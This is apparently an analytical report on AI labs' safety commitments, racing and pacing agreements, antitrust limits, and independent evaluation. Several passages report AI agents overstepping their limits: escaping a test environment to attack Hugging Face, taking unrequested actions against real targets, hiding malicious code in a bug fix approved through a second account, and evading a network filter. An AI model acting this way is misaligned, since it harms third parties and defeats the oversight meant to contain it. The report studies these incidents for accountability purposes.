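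The size of this effect is doubtful, because the model ignores the revenue that laboratories earn from customers during the race. A real laboratory would lose revenue by taking computing power away from customers, so it would probably speed up less than in the model.

The contrast between 53.6 and 4.1 per cent depends on a common rule that, in the model, is close to a halt. The rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. Nearly all the benefit comes from going slowly, since the rule lowers the risk to 5.8 per cent even with only 5 per cent devoted to safety. A more realistic agreement to wait no more than an extra year leaves the risk at 47 per cent, not far below what the larger safety budget achieves.

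In this model, one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk less than a common rule would. When one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce capability research from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls by 18 points, about 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. A laboratory therefore could not truthfully claim that its own restraint makes no difference. But by the model's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in eighty. A voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to keep to the common pace would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

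How rivals respond also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the companies would have anyway. A small act of restraint by one company makes the others slow down slightly if the prize is relatively large, but speed up if it is relatively small. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these cases.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 per cent risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rests on judgment. The racing risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent or the period is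 shorter than about 13 months.

The most important assumption is that safety research produces useful knowledge over time. Otherwise, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that each laboratory picks one speed and keeps to it. The model is good evidence that a conditional promise about safety budgets can leave the race unchanged, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many percentage points to credit to such a promise.

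### One step alone and two that need others

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing a way to slow the AI race. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research.

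The essay has three steps, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes as escalating:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
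3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which would require ways to verify that each side was complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has so far fallen short of what was promised.

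The first step lowers risk directly only if the evaluators find problems and the company fixes them, but it could also make the second step more reliable. A developer that has agreed to limit its training needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and evaluators inside each company could tell it without revealing trade secrets. Amodei linked the two steps himself, writing that voluntary work on standards would "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

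The second step could be a checkpoint. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can attack software on its own with a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer continued. Companies could also limit their training compute, the kind of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Gan's results suggest that a limit on speed would do more than a standard that does not restrict speed. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no such limit, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

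People who agree that the industry should slow down may still disagree about what to slow. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers but would do little about accidents during a company's own testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

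Amodei did not think voluntary coordination was enough. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all the leading American developers "the most effective method of pacing", because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. His follow-up essay in November rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The third step is meant to address that worry, but it is the furthest from ready. Until it is ready, a limit agreed among American companies depends on how large they think their lead over China is, much as Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its lead over other companies.

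### The obstacle of antitrust law

An agreement between rivals to slow AI development is suspect under American competition law, even when its purpose is safety. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but courts read it as banning only unreasonable ones, and they use two main tests to decide which those are. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning a court will condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

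According to Holland & Knight, a pacing agreement could look like a restriction on output, since competitors would be limiting how quickly they improve their products. If a court found no legitimate joint project behind the agreement, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful. Companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable would be in a much stronger legal position. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust liability.

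Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

The law therefore causes the least trouble for steps that a company can take alone. Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate. The same seems true of Anthropic's appendix, which the company adopted by itself and which describes how it will respond to what it observes. Agreements between companies are harder to square with the law, but they could also do the most to change the race. In Gan's model, dividing up safety research would leave every company with the same reason to hurry. The common limit on speed is the kind of agreement that a court might condemn outright.

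Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from working together, even if their fears are exaggerated. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. A developer that has promised to slow down if others do can also use legal uncertainty as a respectable excuse, saying that its lawyers won't let it ask competitors whether they will. An assessor should therefore give little credit for a commitment to coordinate if the company hasn't sought guidance or a waiver.

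The suspicion has a reasonable basis. The American Conservative calls the proposal a cartel and argues that burdensome rules would help established companies like Anthropic at the expense of new ones. Gan can't answer this objection with the model, because its common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves consumers out. Gan accepts that the model does not show an antitrust exemption would be harmless. But the model does support treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices.

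The legal position of a coordinated pause could change with its design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle to the scheme. The obstacle is clearest in the second and third versions, which depend on agreements between competitors. The fourth avoids it, but only because the pause is no longer a voluntary commitment.

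### When a conditional promise deserves credit

Before giving credit for a conditional promise, an assessor should ask whether the company could tell that the condition had been met. A company can see when a rival releases a model and can try to break that model's filter, but it can't easily see how the rival trains its next model or how well it guards the weights. Gan notes that a secret advance would still improve a cheating company's chances under a common rule, and cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Conditional promises about filters on released models are therefore more believable than those about internal research.

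Companies also need to mean the same thing by "safe enough". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. If one company thinks its rival's safeguards are weak and the rival thinks they are strong, both can believe they are keeping their promises while their standards fall. A shared test reduces this danger. For example, several developers could promise to keep a filter that stops at least 95 per cent of a common set of attacks, and an outside body could test each developer's filter. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate.

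Assessors also risk circular reasoning. Suppose developer A promises to keep its filter whatever happens, B promises to keep its own if A does, and C promises to keep its own if both A and B do. If each can see the others' filters, A's promise supports the other two, and A and B are still committed if C lapses. Now suppose A makes its promise depend on C. The three filters may stay on while everyone keeps them, but a single lapse releases all three companies. An assessor who credited each promise by assuming the other two would hold would miss this weakness.

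An assessment should start with the promises that don't depend on what other developers do, then add the conditional promises that those are enough to trigger. Anthropic's commitment to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of competitors is useful because another developer could safely make its own promise depend on it. If a company and all its rivals promise only to match the industry, their promises add nothing, because no unconditional promise triggers them.

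The credit then depends mostly on how rivals behave in a race. Suppose the developer in the worked example promises to keep its filter in calm conditions, but in a race only if all its rivals visibly keep theirs. Suppose also that it keeps this promise 95 per cent of the time when the promise applies. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rivals meet the condition in a race, the credit is about 19 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the credit is about 42 per cent. That is higher than the 29 per cent for the original promise, which was unconditional but which the company would keep only one time in four under pressure. A conditional promise can therefore be worth more than an unconditional one that the company is unlikely to keep under pressure.

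The evidence needed to choose between 19 and 42 per cent is mostly about other companies, so an assessor can't get it by studying only the developer that made the promise. The credit given to the promise can also change when that developer has done nothing, so an assessor should review it whenever a capable rival releases a model or changes its safeguards, without waiting for the developer's next report.

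## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI companies have mostly kept the safety commitments that required little sacrifice. Few of those that required more have been seriously tested, and the results are mixed. OpenAI reportedly never gave its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them, and for about eleven months Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without the biological weapons filters it had promised to maintain. But in the summer of 2026 both companies interrupted valuable work after safety incidents, though in most cases no written promise clearly required them to.

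### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the fifteen companies that signed the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no questions that used the White House's own wording. To assess protection of model weights, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

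A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the relevant action. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45.

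Even the 53 per cent average is a little too high. Four of the questions concern labels for AI-generated images and sound, and many companies got full marks on them because they make no models that generate either. Without those questions, the average would be about 47 per cent.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes average 17.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme against insider threats, and five months after the study's cut-off date Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard covered.

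A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could find only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may also have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company satisfied it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

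Points can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The most widely kept commitments were often in the companies' commercial interest. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Readers can't tell from the scores which of these things companies would have done without promising to.

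Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making each commitment, what they have done about it and what they changed because of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, arranged by theme because the commitments overlap so much. This arrangement makes it harder to check the commitments one by one.

### Publishing the frameworks promised in Seoul

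The companies that signed the Seoul commitments, sixteen originally and four that joined later, promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by December of that year, including two of the late joiners, Magic and Nvidia. So ten of the original sixteen had a framework ten months after the deadline, and at most ten met it. Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute were among those missing from METR's list.

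xAI published its safety framework later than it had promised. It released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed that deadline, and the company published the framework in August.

Some of the published frameworks also leave out the strongest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks stay too high. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, while Cohere's set neither.

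Publishing a safety framework is also becoming a weaker sign of good faith, because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

### Harder promises

Other commitments asked for something more expensive than a document:

| Commitment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would give a fifth of its 2023 computing power to alignment research | The team reportedly never came close to getting it | Broken, on the available evidence |
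| Anthropic would filter requests for help with biological weapons | The filters were off for contractors for about eleven months | Broken by mistake |
| Anthropic would use a fixed threshold for novel weapons | It changed the definition in 2026 | Amended before it applied |
| OpenAI would have safeguards in place for any model at its Critical level | It restricted GPT-6 Astra, but tightened some internal controls only in August 2026 | Kept at release, probably late in development |
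| OpenAI and Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access | OpenAI signed narrower agreements, and Anthropic chose a business partner | Partly kept |

### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was an unusually good promise to test because it specified an amount and a period and required the company to commit a scarce resource.

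The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors and that the team's allocation never came near 20 per cent.

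On the available evidence, OpenAI broke its promise. The team for which it made the promise no longer exists, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would show whether it has used the promised amount of computing power for safety research. OpenAI could argue that it has until July 2027 and that safety research by other teams counts. The promise also became easier to keep as the company grew, because it referred to the computing power of 2023. If OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of it.

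The scores for the White House commitments do not measure how much safety research a company does. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research because the commitment did not specify an amount.

### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but until April 2026 its biological weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes the details from Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

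The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so no warning reached anyone who could have noticed the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, argues that a gap that disabled its own logging was serious whether or not it did any harm.

Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search what the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

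This is reassuring, but Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, which would have given them a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. Yet staff read only 30 of roughly 380 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how many harmful ones the model failed to flag.

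Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and, in its view, serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a project over many short conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that even a single conversation might be enough for an attacker stuck on one step.

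The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and promised to maintain its protections whatever its rivals did. In its first Risk Report, published that month, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It has since changed that rating to low. An assessor who relied on the company's firmest promise would have been wrong about some of the traffic, even though Anthropic had not amended the promise or come under pressure from a rival.

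The effect on the risk depends on how much of it came through the contractors, which nobody knows. If a filter removes 75 per cent of the risk wherever it runs, as in the worked example, but a tenth of the risk comes through a channel it does not cover, it removes only 67.5 per cent of the total. A channel's share of traffic is a poor guide to its share of the risk, because a small group of badly vetted users could account for much of the danger.

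The August report describes other, similar failures. An employee whose AI use was not monitored set agents to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. In another case, transcripts that the company meant to exclude entered the training data for several generations of models because a filter was misconfigured. Before crediting a safeguard, an assessor should therefore ask for evidence of its coverage, such as the total number of requests and the number the filter checked.

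### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's policy sets a separate threshold for AI that helps with *novel* chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, a May 2026 revision changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

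Significant help seems much the same as significant uplift, so the models might well have crossed the old threshold. The new threshold may still be a better measure of danger. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

He expects Anthropic and its rivals to change or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed one. If he is right, an assessor who relies on a threshold is relying on the company's judgement at the time. An assessor can reveal changes to a threshold by checking each new model against the old definition as well as the current one.

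### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the version METR quotes, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model, which could create a new kind of threat, needs safeguards even during development.

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, while a small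 group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

OpenAI therefore appears to have kept the part of the rule that concerns release, although the company itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version with the cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29 per cent of simulated runs. This shows how much depends on the safeguards, but the test did not measure how well they work in the released version.

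The record on development is worse. A company learns that a model has a dangerous ability only by testing it, so the model may already have had it for weeks by then. Some work on Astra was evidently going on under controls that, by 7 August, OpenAI considered too weak. If the model was already at the Critical level, the safeguards came late. OpenAI's controls on other internal work had clearly failed in July, during the Hugging Face attack.

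An assessor should also check which version of OpenAI's safety rules applied. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite them after the attack, so OpenAI may not have judged its safeguards in September against the version METR quoted in December 2025.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies slowed down in the months after the attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and reward. The pause covered training to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

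In late July, the AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times, using several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one, it hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

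OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the September incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government sites. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

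These decisions were costly, but it is unclear how many of them a written promise required. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and Astra was officially classed as Critical by September. If the incident showed that the safeguards on such models were inadequate, continuing would have broken that rule. The case that the framework required the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker, because the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has no separate category for a tendency to exceed instructions. But a model that is good at hacking and exceeds its instructions is an obvious cybersecurity risk.

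Anthropic had no promise to keep, since in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. It had also held back its Mythos models from general release earlier in the year because of their hacking abilities, but its policy, which sets no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require this.

The companies' restraint in 2026 was therefore only loosely connected to their written commitments. The pauses are encouraging evidence that the companies are willing to stop, and they should raise an assessor's estimate that they would do so in a race. But the pauses mostly followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies or threatened to, some of them with regulators watching. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a test result that only its own staff had seen. The closest example of that is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which still came after a summer of public failures.

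### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges of September 2026 covered both the embedded evaluators' access and what they could publish. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence".

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, however, two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

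Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is a form of editorial control.

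Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

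OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's is the best documented. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI checking four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

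Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

This is real access, and no law required OpenAI to grant it. But Amodei had proposed permanent teams, while OpenAI is running a pilot in which evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

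OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that pledge. The accord is less demanding, since it commits companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept that commitment. A company with several overlapping promises can choose to report on the easiest, so an assessor should measure it against the strongest one it has not publicly withdrawn.

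By early December, the embedded evaluators had not yet reduced any risk that outsiders could measure. Apollo's team was only weeks into its four-month placement, and a safeguard improves only if the company acts on what the evaluators find.

### What so short a record can support

Hard tests are so rare that even a good result leaves much uncertainty. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every level of reliability under pressure, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, and the company then passes two of three hard tests. There is a 90 per cent chance that its true reliability lies between about 25 and 90 per cent, which in the worked example means a residual risk between 2.6 and 1.2 per cent. Keeping the risk within 2 per cent requires 53 per cent reliability, and the chance that the company reaches that level is only about 64 per cent.

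That calculation optimistically assumes that the tests are independent and equally relevant. OpenAI's failure to provide computing power in 2023 and 2024 may be weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model today.

Assessors also see only some of the failures, and one with no victim and no leak could stay secret indefinitely. The public knows about the missing filters because Anthropic chose to describe them, about four months after fixing the problem. Other failures became public through leaks, as with the computing power, or through victims, as when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including one of its most capable.

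Anthropic says that finding the missing filters makes it more likely that the company has similar undiscovered problems. It gave one of its models access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of the August report. The model's review objected to the full redaction of an incident that it described as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic published the objection without disclosing the incident.

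Counting known failures would therefore make Anthropic look less reliable than developers that disclose nothing. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. An assessor should treat this lack of disclosure as missing evidence and ask every developer which of its users, staff and contractors can reach a model without going through the filter, a question Anthropic had failed to ask itself in February.

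## How do independent assessors check what a company promises?

Independent assessors check a company's promises by reading what it has published, examining its private records or testing its safeguards. With all three methods, they learn more about what the company does now than about what it would do in a race with competitors. METR, which has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, works partly from private evidence, while some other groups grade companies from documents alone.

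### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence about the weapons filter in the worked example could range from a remark in an interview to an assessor's findings after months inside the company. The table lists the kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The chief executive says the filter will stay on | The company is willing to be quoted | Almost everything, since a careless company could say the same |
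| Written policy | The safety framework requires the filter | What staff are supposed to do, in words that outsiders can quote back | Whether the company will follow the policy or amend it |
| Published result | The company reports that the filter stopped 95% of attacks | What the company says it found on one occasion | Whether the filter will be as good, or still running, next year |
| Internal records | Logs show which requests the filter checked | How much traffic the filter covered, and how staff handled exceptions | What the company will do in conditions that the records do not include |
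| Test of the safeguard | An outsider attacks the filter for a week | How well the filter resists that attacker | Whether the company will keep it, and how it will fare against better attackers |
| Resident observer | An outsider works inside the company for months | Whether daily practice matches the policy, perhaps including practice under pressure | What happens once the observer leaves |

The order is only a rough guide. An assessor learns more about the filter's strength from a week of attacking it than from months of watching staff at work, but learns little about the company's resolve to keep its promises. Attacks can also miss gaps in coverage. In early 2026, a tester who attacked Claude through Anthropic's public service would have found working filters, while requests from contractors were going through unfiltered.

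A published result is not always more useful than a policy. The result is evidence that a company can do something, but assessors may look to the policy for evidence that it means to continue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded companies on their safety frameworks alone. It left out research papers and model cards, the documents that companies publish about individual models, because these may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but unless its framework also promised such work, the graders could not rule out that it was a discontinued experiment.

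A resident observer can also deter a company from breaking its promises. Suppose again that a developer would gain $500 million by breaking a promise and lose $2 billion in business if the public found out. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $200 million, so breaking the promise pays. If an observer raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss rises to $1.2 billion and breaking the promise no longer pays. But if the company can remove the finding from the observer's report, the chance of exposure falls back towards 10 per cent. The terms on which observers can publish therefore matter as much as their access.

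### A survey of sixteen employees

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main worry is that automated AI research could bring more dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic's policy attaches its most demanding plans to the threshold for automating research, so anyone who checks whether a model has crossed it is also checking whether those promises are due.

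METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, shows how thin the evidence in that report was. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

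The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it.

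METR was uneasy about Anthropic's follow-up to the employee survey because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR found no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The questionnaire's wording may also have biased people towards reassuring answers. They read at the start that it was one of the company's main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, METR already doubted that people can judge such things well, especially for a model they have hardly used.

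Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and AI could dramatically accelerate progress without doing so. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, the danger would be much the same. METR also thought that AI research was probably an early indicator for other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for treating it as one.

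METR graded each of its disagreements with Anthropic's report as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would probably overturn the report's conclusion. It found several significant disagreements and no critical ones, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on months of people using Opus 4.6 with no credible account of it automating a dangerous field.

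That was a reasonable way to judge Opus 4.6, but it would be a poor way to check a promise to withhold a dangerous model, because evidence from months of safe public use exists only after the model's release. The review was also slow compared with the pace of development. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished text on 27 April, and its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

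The review did lead to better evidence, or at least to a more accurate account of it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the sixteenth employee, and recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the expected corrections, and it advises people to read the first. In a pilot review the year before, METR and Anthropic had both revised their texts several times as they exchanged drafts. Reviewing the uncorrected report is a useful precaution because readers who see only the final versions may think the company was right from the beginning, even if it corrected a bad argument at the reviewer's request.

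### Four companies at once

Someone reviewing a company's own report is limited to the questions the company has chosen to answer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead set the question itself, asking whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without permission and resist attempts to stop them. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

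The exercise had several stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
2. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
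4. The companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

The companies could comment on the draft, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

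METR examined companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, without waiting for a release. This suits the checking of promises because a company's promises about security or monitoring also apply between releases, and its most capable model is often one that only its own staff can use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, during roughly the same period, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

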